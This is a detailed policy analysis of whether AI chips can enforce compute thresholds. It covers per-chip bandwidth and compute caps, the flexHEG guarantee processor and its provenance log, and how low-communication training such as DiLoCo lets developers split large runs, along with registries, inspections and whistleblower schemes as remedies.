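The effect of the 1 GB/s limit depends heavily on whether it applies to each chip or to a whole set. If it applied to each chip, a set of 128 could send 128 GB/s in total, close to the 131 GB/s that Llama's training needed. Each exchange would take 6.3 seconds, so at worst, with no computation during exchanges, the run would take about twice as long. If the limit applied to the whole set, an exchange would take 13.5 minutes. To limit a set of 128 to 1 Mbit/s, a designer can give each chip an equal share of just under 1 KB/s, which the chip can enforce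 with its own counter, so the members don't have to add up their traffic.

### Replacing a failed chip

Chip failures are a practical problem for a rule that depends on a set's membership, but not for the other rules. At the 2 per cent annual failure rate assumed earlier for a sealed rack, a set of 128 chips has a 92 per cent chance of losing at least one within a year.

The simplest response is to let the set shrink. At that failure rate, about 116 of the 128 chips would still work after five years. But software often divides a model evenly among 64 or 128 chips and may not run well on 127. Petrie and Aarne list two ways to keep hardware reliable: allowing regular maintenance and designing the system to tolerate partial failure. A factory could include spare chips in the set from the start, but if the owner can use them all at once, 12 spares raise the limit from 128 to 140.

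To replace a chip properly, the manufacturer or a regulator has to sign a new membership that includes the new chip's key. The owner can deliver the signed message by hand, but the set depends on an outside party for as long as it needs repairs. That party cannot easily check a claimed failure, because a working chip that the owner has unplugged does not respond either.

The signer may not need to check whether chips reported as failed have really failed. Suppose each membership list has a version number, names at most 128 chips, and replaces the previous version in each chip that accepts it. Suppose too that chips with different versions refuse to exchange data at high speed. If an owner falsely reports 64 failures and gets 64 new chips, the 64 chips reported as failed can keep working with one another under the old version, but not with the updated set. The owner then has 192 working chips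 in two sets of at most 128, and gains no more than by buying another set. Without the version check, a chip could belong to two overlapping sets and pass data between them, and a series of replacements could link any number of chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes enforcing the limit outside the chip, using special network equipment between pods. This avoids the replacement problem because technicians could replace any accelerator without a signature. A physical switch in the equipment would allow either a very slow connection or a normal fast one. The fast setting would be available about once every 48 hours to load new models, since loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days. The equipment would work with chips that developers already own and, by the paper's estimate, could be ready in under two years.

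However, the accelerators themselves would enforce nothing. Inspectors would have to visit the data centre and watch the switches on camera, and each pod might need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links. A government that left the agreement could restore the fast connections almost immediately, whereas a limit built into the chips would remain until someone defeated it.

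## The total compute of a training run

The EU and California set their thresholds on the total computation behind a model, which neither a cap on each chip nor a limit on its links measures. A chip that could determine that total could stop at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP regardless of how many chips its owner had.

### One chip in two runs

Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days. At full speed, each chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so the run takes about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. Another developer divides 100,000 H100s into 100 groups of 1,000. All the groups start from the same weights, and each trains on its own share of the data for 30 days. A server then averages the 100 results into one model. That run takes about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU's threshold and California's.

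Suppose the same chip could be in either run, and its group has the same data and starting weights in both. For 30 days, the chip holds the same keys and the same numbers in memory, and receives the same data from the same 999 partners. Firmware that stops it in the large run also stops it in the small one, so a rule on total compute fails the two-situations test.

Developers normally combine results far more often than once a month, so the numbers reaching the chip would differ between the runs. The chip still couldn't work out the size of the run from them. It can't infer a run's size from the volume of its traffic, just as it can't infer a cluster's size that way. An average over more data is less noisy, but a small cluster can get the same effect by processing more data before each exchange.

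### The terms of the sum

The total for a model is a sum over the *N* chips that worked on it:

*T* = *E* + *s_1* × *c_1* + *s_2* × *c_2* + … + *s_N* × *c_N*

Here *c_i* is the number of operations that chip *i* performed, *s_i* is the fraction of them that served this model, and *E* is the compute that went into the starting weights. A chip can count its own operations but cannot determine any of the other terms.

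Listing the chips used in a training run poses the same problem as the second-chip rule, but for many more chips. The fraction of each chip's work that went into the run is also hard to establish, because chips divide their time between tasks. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer that claims to spend 80 per cent of its compute on running finished models and 20 per cent on training, when the whole data centre is working on one large run. A chip's own records might show what kind of arithmetic it did, but not whether a result went into a particular model, because that depends on what the owner did with the result after it left the chip.

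Earlier compute also leaves no trace that a chip can read. A chip can verify that *E* is zero if it generates the random starting weights itself. If it loads the weights from a file, the file is the same size whether training them took 10^22 FLOP or 10^26.

### Hard cases for the definition

Even a chip with all this information would need a definition of which operations count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes a recital of the EU's AI Act that counts everything a developer does to make a model more capable before releasing it, including fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data as well as pre-training. A 2025 study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues, also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in deployed models, with specific exclusions. The Commission's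 own guidelines use a similar test, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Resumed training is the simplest case. Software regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that training can continue after a fault. Petrie and Aarne cite 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3. A run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP interrupted that often at even intervals would be split into stretches of about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, each less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Nobody disputes that the earlier stretches count toward the total, but a chip receives only a file of weights, whether it is resuming after a fault or continuing a run that its owner split on purpose.

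People also disagree about whether a fine-tuned model's total should include the compute used to train the original model. Suppose a small company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B with 10^21 FLOP, about 12 days' work for one H100. If the rule counts earlier compute, the model is over the EU's threshold before the company starts; otherwise, the total is a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Under the guidelines of the European Commission (2025), a company whose changes to a systemic-risk model make it the new version's provider inherits the presumption of high-impact capabilities and the duty to notify.

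*Training Compute Thresholds* argues for leaving fine-tuning out of the total because the evidence linking compute to capability concerns pre-training, fine-tuning usually takes much less compute, and downstream developers do it too often for anyone to measure. The paper gives Swift as an exception, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Excluding fine-tuning would hardly matter for most models, but it would give a developer near the threshold a reason to move work into that stage.

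Failed runs can change the total much more. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, a project with a final run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP uses 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so it exceeds the EU's threshold only if the other work counts. The final run's share can be much smaller in research. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that training the final models took less than 4 per cent of the project's compute, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent.

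Erben and colleagues' proposed default seems to exclude a run whose weights the developer discards, since that run updates no deployed model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) instead argues for counting all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, because developers can game narrow definitions. A chip could not apply the narrower definition even with perfect communication, because the developer may not decide to discard a run until weeks after the chip did the arithmetic.

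A single compute total for each model is not enough to calculate the total for a merged model. Developers can merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their weights. Averaging two models of 10^11 weights takes only about 2 × 10^11 FLOP, or 0.2 milliseconds on an H100. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and two fine-tuned versions of it took another 10^24 each. The merged model's total is 8 × 10^24. Adding the totals of the two versions gives 1.4 × 10^25, which counts the base model twice and wrongly puts the merged model over the EU's threshold. Calculating the correct total requires knowing which training the two versions share.

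Synthetic data is training text that another model wrote, and producing it can take more compute than the training itself. *It's All Training* (2026) reports a project to train small language models entirely on synthetic text. The project used 16,044 H100-hours, including 10,804 for generating text and 4,936 for training. These figures exclude 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that produced some of the early training material.

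In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) counts the usual 6 FLOP per student weight per token for training the student, plus 2 FLOP per teacher weight per token for the teacher to score the text. This formula leaves out the teacher's own training. The table applies it to a student with 10^10 weights, a teacher with 10^12 weights, and 10^12 tokens of text. The last row adds the teacher's training on 10^13 tokens.

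| Compute included | Running total | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring line of Scher and colleagues (10^22) |
| Teacher's scoring | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Training ban of Scher and colleagues (10^24) |
| Teacher's own training | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act (10^25) |

The largest of the three totals for one student is about a thousand times the smallest. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* calls omitting the teacher's training the "distillation loophole". The Commission's guidelines at least partly close it by also counting the original model's compute toward the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The student's chips receive only text, and the same sentence could have come from a person or from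 a model with a trillion weights.

Honest developers also differ in which stages of training they count. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, compares the model's training compute with that of other models and warns that the figures don't all include the same stages. Its own figure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

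Several chips together might be able to establish a training run's total compute even if no single chip can. If each chip kept a signed record of its work and sent it along with its results, the chip that ended up with the finished weights would also have the records of how they were computed. The flexHEG proposal relies on this idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues) proposes that each chip add a "receipt" for its operations, and Petrie and Aarne work out the engineering.

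The design adds a small computer, the guarantee processor, inside the accelerator's protective enclosure. It reads the accelerator's data and instructions, compares them with the rules, signs statements about them and can block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne want it to be separate from the accelerator's own logic so that its design can be made public and audited by outsiders without revealing the manufacturer's trade secrets. Ideally it would be fast enough to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, so that it could recompute random samples and check that the accelerator followed its instructions.

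Petrie and Aarne propose an interlock, a component on the path by which data enters and leaves the accelerator, to keep the owner from falsifying the readings that the guarantee processor relies on. The owner cannot route data around the interlock without opening the enclosure, and the interlock requires little information about how the accelerator works inside. It can also encrypt outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power, or the equivalent in dedicated circuits.

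Their preferred place for the interlock is the network card, because a company other than the accelerator's manufacturer could build and install one. But accelerators in the same server exchange data over NVLink without using the network card, so an interlock on the card cannot separate one accelerator's work from its neighbours'. The server or the whole rack then becomes the unit that counts operations, and the protective enclosure has to surround all of it.

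### Forming an encrypted cluster

Before a workload starts, the developer declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor reads this map and lists the partners it will send to. It then needs their public keys, and Petrie and Aarne give two ways to get them:

- In the version with an outside approver, the guarantee processor sends its list to a governance system. The system returns the keys and a certificate of approval, which can set limits on bandwidth or time.
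- In the decentralised version, the guarantee processor looks up the keys in a table stored on the device.

The remaining steps are the same. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key, encrypts it so that only its listed partners can read it, and sends it to them so they can decrypt the data that follows. An accelerator often sends the same data to many others, so each sender saves work by using one session key for all its partners. However, an attacker who breaks into one device obtains the session keys of every device that sends to it and could forge their messages. To limit this risk, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of past traffic with their private keys. Network switches that add up gradients in transit also need guarantee processors, because they have to decrypt the data.

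Only the approver version needs live contact with an outside party, who learns the layout of every cluster before the work starts. A stored table of a million 32-byte keys takes up only 32 MB, but a table loaded at the factory in 2027 has no entries for chips made in 2028. The owner could add them by loading a newer signed table, but the chip would then depend on a signer again. Alternatively, the manufacturer could issue a certificate for each chip's key. Older chips could then check newer ones, but they would also keep accepting a stolen key.

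### Counting with three chips

Once chips can recognise one another, the interlock can keep a log of every source that may have contributed to the data on its chip. The procedure has four steps:

1. The chip powers off for long enough to clear its memory. When it starts again, the interlock creates a random session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. The count rises as the accelerator works.
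3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists each session number with its FLOP count.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

Suppose chips A, B and C work on one model, with their work measured in units of 10^18 FLOP. The table compares the log with a simpler scheme in which each chip keeps a single running tally and adds to it the tally that arrives with each message.

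| Event | Log on the receiving chip | Sum of the log | Single tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2 units and sends its result to B and C | A 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B performs 1 unit and sends its result to C | A 2, B 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C performs 4 units and sends its result to A, which has performed 3 more units meanwhile | A 5, B 1, C 4 | 10 | 14 |

The chips performed 5, 1 and 4 units, so the correct total is 10. The single tally goes wrong when B's message reaches C, because B's tally of 3 includes 2 units from A that C has already added. In the log, those 2 units have A's session number, so C identifies them as already counted and adds only B's unit. C's message to A contains an old count of 2 for A, but the interlock keeps the newer count of 5.

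With a limit of 12 units, the single tally would stop chip A even though the run is lawful. With a limit of 8, A's interlock can reject C's message, because accepting it would bring the sum to 10. B's log still adds up to 3 at the end, because B has received nothing since A's first message. B has no count for the whole run and doesn't need one, because the rule limits the compute behind the data each chip holds.

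The log also handles some of the hard cases. When the developer saves a checkpoint, the interlock attaches a signed copy of the log. If A restarts with a new session number, loads the checkpoint and performs 2 more units, its log has four entries that add up to 12. When a developer merges two fine-tuned models, the sessions that trained the base model appear in both logs, and the merged log lists them only once.

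Petrie and Aarne calculate that each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log of a million sources would fill roughly 30 MB. This is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training, but much larger than a short message unless some devices summarised the log. They also address the fact that an accelerator may go on computing while it sends a long result, so the later part of the result could depend on operations missing from the log sent at the start. The sender therefore adds a margin for these operations in advance, and the interlock halts the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it. The error doesn't build up, because receivers keep the highest count for each session and don't add successive ones.

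The log measures the compute that *could* have influenced a result, which differs from the sum that any of the laws describes. If C spent 3 of its 4 units answering customers' questions, all 4 still count unless the owner restarts C between jobs. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the log may also miss work toward messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at generating training text. If a developer runs a thousand attempts on a thousand chips and passes on only the best, the log will contain one chip's work, which is an undercount under a definition that counts failed attempts.

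### Peer chips as outside information

A peer's log is outside information for a single accelerator. A chip with a guarantee processor but no partners has only its own entry in its log, so it can't determine a training run's total compute any better than any other sealed chip can. The total has to come from messages, as Chandy and Misra's theorem requires, and the chip relies on the factory key and enclosure of every chip the messages pass through.

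The logs, however, travel between the owner's own machines, and no regulator has to receive them. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report with nearly the same title as the memo, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) expected the design to work without an internet connection and a regulator to need to send almost nothing but firmware updates. Peer chips are therefore compatible with the memo's privacy claim, as long as the cluster uses stored keys and not an approver.

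By April 2025 the same four researchers had become more cautious. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes the original vision, in which devices never report to anyone and no authority needs to know who owns them, as probably infeasible, at least in early versions. The researchers doubt that a device can check every relevant rule by itself or that anyone could justify complete trust in an untried enclosure, so they expect occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations. These doubts concern tampering and vaguer rules more than the log's arithmetic, which is fairly simple. But the log is still only a design, and both its description and the argument that it works come from the people who proposed it.

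### Chips without the mechanism and data without a record

Suppose B is an ordinary accelerator with no guarantee processor, and A's result reaches C only through B. C's log then omits B's 1 unit, and also A's 2 units because B did not pass on A's log. If C accepts the data, its log shows only its own 4 units, although 7 went into the result. Similarly, a developer could do 90 per cent of a 10^26-FLOP run on ordinary chips and the rest on flexHEG chips, whose logs would show only 10^25 FLOP.

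An interlock could refuse all data that arrives without a log, but this would also block training text, which has no log. Petrie and Aarne would have the interlock record the hash and size of each unlogged input and allow small amounts freely. But a training set of 10^13 tokens, at 17 bits each, takes up about 21 terabytes, while a checkpoint of a 100-billion-weight model takes up 0.2 terabytes. Any allowance large enough for the text would also admit about 100 such checkpoints, so the chip needs some other way to distinguish text from checkpoints.

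An auditor could inspect samples of the data and sign a statement that people wrote it. The chip would then compare hashes. This works only as far as the auditor can recognise machine-written text, and it requires the developer to show the data to somebody, which is close to what the memo was meant to avoid.

Petrie and Aarne's other solution is for the chip to accept data without a history only if an auditor or a public blockchain recorded its hash some months earlier. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the delay is three months, a developer who wants 10^27 has to train in ten stages, with nine waits that add up to 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and 30 months.) A sealed chip has no calendar, so it cannot apply this rule alone, but a signed date is enough to prove that the waiting time has passed. The delay would also apply to fresh news and other new training text.

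A delay of seconds might be enough to hinder parallel runs that exchange data constantly, and the interlock could impose it alone by holding incoming data in a buffer. The delay would do little against the 100 groups described at the start of this section, which exchange data once a month.

If every chip has a guarantee processor, each of those groups can finish its 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP without breaking a limit of 10^25. The log takes effect only when a chip tries to average the groups' results, because the combined log then comes to 2.6 × 10^26 and the chip's interlock blocks the operation. By then all the training is done, and a developer with unencrypted copies of the weights can average them on an ordinary processor in seconds.

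To prevent this, flexHEG devices would have to release weights only in encrypted form, for other flexHEG devices. That would stop a developer from publishing a model or running it on a customer's own hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes allowing unencrypted releases below a cautious threshold, on the guess that further work on a model outside flexHEG devices would probably add no more capability than a tenfold increase in compute. If so, a regulator who wanted to keep every model below the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP would have to block unencrypted releases above about 10^25 FLOP.

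Encryption does not stop a developer from training several models, each within the limit, and sending each question to the one that handles it best. The models exchange almost no data, so no log combines their compute totals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects such a system to be weaker than one large model. It suggests that regulators look for many similar training runs happening at the same time, which would require developers to report their runs.

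The same report partly addresses the problem of missing chips. A developer could add up the receipts for all the work in a data centre and show that they account for its full capacity, leaving no room for an undeclared run. But the verifier would have to learn that capacity from another source, because the receipts don't show how many chips issued none.

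## Splitting a large run among chips that each obey the rule

Splitting means dividing a training run above a threshold so that every chip stays within its own limit. It takes three forms, which defeat different limits:

- Using more chips defeats a cap on each chip's operations, because a run of *T* operations under a cap of *C* needs only *T*/*C* chips. It also defeats the fixed set, because a developer can buy many sets and combine their results.
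- Taking more time defeats limits on speed and renewable allowances. If each chip may perform 10^20 FLOP a week, 10,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 weeks. A lifetime cap resists this, because the count never resets.
- Involving more owners defeats a ration for each company. A sealed chip cannot enforce such a ration, since it cannot identify its owner's other chips, but a regulator could limit the offline licences it issues to each buyer. Ansari describes a related practice, "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold. The name comes from bank customers who split up transactions to avoid money-laundering checks.

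An owner can also disguise one kind of work as another, for example by making training look like the use of a finished model. Better measurement on the chip might expose a disguise, but it does not help against splitting, because every reading is already accurate.

### Groups that train alone

The arithmetic is easy to divide, but groups of chips in an ordinary training run exchange gradients after every step. Over slow links, a split run is practical only if each group can train for long stretches without communicating with the others.

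Low-communication training lets chips that each obey the rule share a large run. Researchers developed it for ordinary reasons, such as using chips in several places at once and keeping a run going when some chips fail. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large cloud companies that train across several of their own sites and communities that pool their members' chips over the internet.

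The basic idea is older than today's language models. Several groups start with identical copies of a model, train on different data for a number of steps, and then average their weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it to language models at Google DeepMind. (The name stands for distributed low-communication training.) Their method does more than average. For each weight, it calculates

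Δ = the average, over all groups, of (starting value − group's final value)

and then treats Δ as if it were a gradient from one large training step.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and after several hundred steps one group has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The average change, Δ, is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo also applies momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds lowered the weight too, the new value is somewhat below 0.92. Both groups start the next round from that value. With eight groups, Douillard and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training on a standard collection of web text while communicating 500 times less.

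Later versions removed more of the waiting. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the weights in pieces while the groups continue to train. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a Google team, describes a system in which each group sends its results to a central program that merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails or falls behind doesn't hold up the rest. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so something broke down more than once a minute. Eight decoupled groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for conventional training that could drop the broken parts.

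*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that model quality held up in tests on models of up to 9 billion weights. Combining two generations of Google's chips in one run also caused no loss of quality, even though the slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18 per cent. In a separate test, a model of 12 billion weights was trained across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, about a hundredth of the speed of a single network card in an AI cluster.

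### The largest public runs

Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-weight version of its Nemotron-4 model across two data centres, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Runs that pool chips over the internet are smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and compares it with two predecessors, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller run, Pluralis-8B, that relied mainly on consumer graphics cards. The compute estimates in the table assume the usual 6 FLOP per weight per token.

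| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant-72B run. At least 70 participants joined, with about 17 contributing at any one time, each with eight or more high-end Nvidia accelerators. The Pluralis-8B run lasted 40 days and used 330 contributors' machines, which joined and left throughout. Each machine held only one part of the model, so no contributor ever had the complete weights. A chip in such a run has even less evidence of what is being trained than a chip in an ordinary cluster.

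Split runs lose efficiency in two ways. The first is the time groups spend waiting for one another's results, which has shrunk quickly. In INTELLECT-1, the groups computed for about 38 minutes, then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82 per cent of the time computing. Covenant-72B's participants, who trained a model seven times as large, computed for 20 minutes and synchronised for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing.

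The groups also learn less from each operation, because their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates this loss from a Google team's experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). It finds that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times the compute of a central cluster, though Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive. The Google team found almost no difference in test scores with eight groups (64.1 against 64.4 per cent on average). This is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, because scores rise slowly with compute, so a small gap in scores can correspond to a large difference in compute. The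 Google team also found that the gap narrows as models grow, which would make the sixfold estimate too high for a frontier model.

Pluralis-8B's measured efficiency was 63 per cent of a central H100 cluster's. Efficiency here means tokens processed per unit of available computing power, so the figure includes losses from slow home connections and from machines that leave without warning.

Lidin and colleagues also compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 against 65.6 per cent), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage (80.6 against 84.3). They caution that the models differ in data and training recipe. Better training text could have made up for a loss from splitting, so the comparison shows that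 such a run can produce a respectable model but doesn't measure how much splitting reduced the model's quality.

Covenant-72B's published details imply that each participant sent about 2 GB per round, or one byte for every 2.6 billion FLOP. That exceeds the example cap a chip could place on its own traffic, one byte per 4 billion FLOP, by a factor of about 1.5, whereas ordinary training exceeds it by a factor of 10,000. A limit of 1 Mbit/s on each participant's outside traffic would slow the run much more, because each round's 20 minutes of computing would be followed by more than four hours of sending data.

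### Whether cost is enough of a deterrent

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled low-communication training and found that runs above the existing thresholds appeared possible from clusters smaller than every proposed reporting size, though the cost rises steeply with scale. MIRI published both this study and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which the study recommends tightening. Rahman extrapolates the efficiency figures far beyond the underlying experiments, which used at most 16 groups and 16 billion weights. The model also assumes that the developer has enough good training text and is willing to train for up to two years. Rahman considers the general finding robust but sees substantial uncertainty in the figures above 10^26 FLOP.

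Many people in the field expect the cost to deter developers from splitting runs. Rahman estimates that a 10^25 run over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as a centralised one, and calls the extra expense "economically unpalatable" at present. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that, even when electricity is scarce, these companies will build sites of several gigawatts before they divide a run among sites.

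Volunteers and small companies would struggle to collect enough chips. At the end of 2025, the largest active network that Epoch AI found trained at about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier data centre. Such projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, the networks would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather so much hardware this decade.

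This is a good argument that split runs will not overtake the frontier soon, but it is weaker for thresholds, which stay fixed as the frontier moves. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that size could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold. Training Covenant-72B already took nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban a run.

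The comparison with a central cluster also assumes that the developer is allowed to use one. If a rule forbids the central run, the alternative to splitting is having no model at all, and Rahman expects some developers to pay the cost of splitting. That cost deters people looking for a cheap way to train, but it has much less effect on a government that wants a particular model.

Part of the cost in Rahman's model comes from the outside monitoring it assumes. A developer needs small sites and slow connections only if somebody registers large clusters and looks for unregistered ones. If the only rules were inside the chips, the developer could keep all the chips in one building on a fast network, and only the chips' own limits would add cost.

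### Tighter limits on every chip

A local rule can prevent splitting only by becoming stricter for every chip. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI hardware in the world at the end of 2025, with less than 2 per cent in the largest data centre. If a developer controlled 1 per cent of the total, or 157,000 H100-equivalents, a lifetime cap on each chip's computation strict enough to stop a run of 10^26 FLOP would limit every H100 in the world to about a week of work.

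The inefficiency of splitting helps the regulator a little. A split run of 10^26 FLOP produces a weaker model than a central run of the same size, so a developer who wants equal quality has to use more operations, all of which count toward the cap. At Epoch AI's factor of six, the regulator could set the cap six times higher and still prevent a model as good as one from a central run of 10^26 FLOP. But better training methods would reduce that margin, and a sealed chip would keep the old cap.

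Limiting memory as well as speed is more selective. In low-communication training, each group normally holds a complete copy of the model, along with the gradients and running averages needed for training, so a cap on a group's memory limits the size of the model it can train. A speed limit alone can still allow a group to hold a large model, because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman proposes requiring any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to register even if it is slow. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, also lists a memory limit as a possible response to split runs.

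A chip can apply a version of this limit without outside information. The factory sets how much memory each chip has and how many chips belong to a fixed set, which determines the set's total memory. A set with 1,280 GB could run a trained model of 640 billion weights at 2 bytes each, but by Rahman's estimate it could train a model only about a seventh that size.

A developer could get around the limit by dividing one copy of the model among several sets, but the sets would have to exchange intermediate results for every batch of text. The Pluralis-8B run did this over the internet by compressing those results about a hundredfold, so it is possible, at least for a small model. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by roughly half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. This makes a secret run easier to find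 if someone is looking for it.

The burden on owners depends on whether exceeding the limit requires registration or stops the chips. Under Rahman's proposal, owners of ordinary workstations and eight-chip servers would fall below the limit, and owners above it would have to register. A rule enforced only by the chips can't rely on registration, so the chips would have to stop working together beyond the limit. A hospital or university that wanted to run an open model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 GB of memory at 2 bytes per weight, more than a permitted set of chips could hold. The rule would permanently prevent it from running the model this way, even though it had never intended to train anything.

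The encrypted log kept by linked chips works better against splitting than any limit on a single chip, because the log travels with the data however many owners the chips have and however many months the work takes. It still misses work done on ordinary chips, and the Google team's results suggest that older chips could do part of a run without harming the model.

### Registries, inspections and whistleblowers

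The remaining remedies need people outside the chip. A chip registry records who owns each accelerator and when it changes hands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because split training lets many data centres act as one and partly because few companies make the chips. A registry covers one type of product from a small number of factories, which also answers the sceptic Mueller, cited by Ansari, who holds that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take unrealistic control over all computing infrastructure.

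A registry is particularly useful against split runs because they are inefficient and so need more chips. If it covered most of the world's accelerators, a developer would have trouble collecting enough unrecorded ones. Its main gap is hardware sold before the registry began, which will remain useful for years.

Regulators could also require smaller clusters to register. *The Closing Window* warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive, because it would cover smaller owners who have nothing to do with frontier training. Monitoring internet traffic would intrude on still more people, and Rahman expects a capable developer to defeat it.

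Inspectors can visit suspected sites at short notice, as the United States and Russia did at each other's nuclear facilities. Evidence from one site may lead them to others. But a run that tolerates the loss of a group will also continue if one site is closed, so Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time.

Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware and become more effective as a run is split across more sites, because more staff could report it. Rahman's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules, but not unauthorised training.

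Rahman rates registries that also verify chips' locations as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. Whistleblower programmes work well against private developers but poorly against states, because the government offering the reward may be unable to reach an informant abroad. All these measures require a government to collect information about owners, sites or staff, which the proposal in the flexHEG memo was meant to make unnecessary.

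## The purpose of a workload

Limits on operations, links and memory also restrict people who aren't training anything. A chip that could recognise training could limit it without restricting them, and splitting a run would not help a developer, because every chip in a split run still has to train. Some proposals would also restrict what people use chips for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) asks whether data-centre records can show that a training run exceeds a threshold, and whether they can show that a job running a finished model involves malicious cyber activity. A chip has much less evidence about whether a job is malicious than about whether it is training, because malice depends mostly on what the owner means to do, while training depends on the computation.

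### Operations, kinds of job and purposes

| Question | Example of an answer | Where the evidence is | What a chip can establish alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which operations are running? | Multiplying two matrices of 16-bit numbers | In the chip's instructions | The exact answer |
| What kind of job is it? | Training, serving a model, simulating the weather | In the order and rhythm of the operations, partly on other chips | A likely answer, which the owner can try to falsify |
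| What is the job for? | Finding a medicine, spying on a rival | In the owner's plans | Nothing |

A chip has complete information about its operations, because each instruction specifies the type, size and number format of the calculation. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that proposes identifying AI work by the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. A chip can calculate that share exactly. But training a model and serving it both consist mostly of such instructions, so a high share can't be used to tell them apart.

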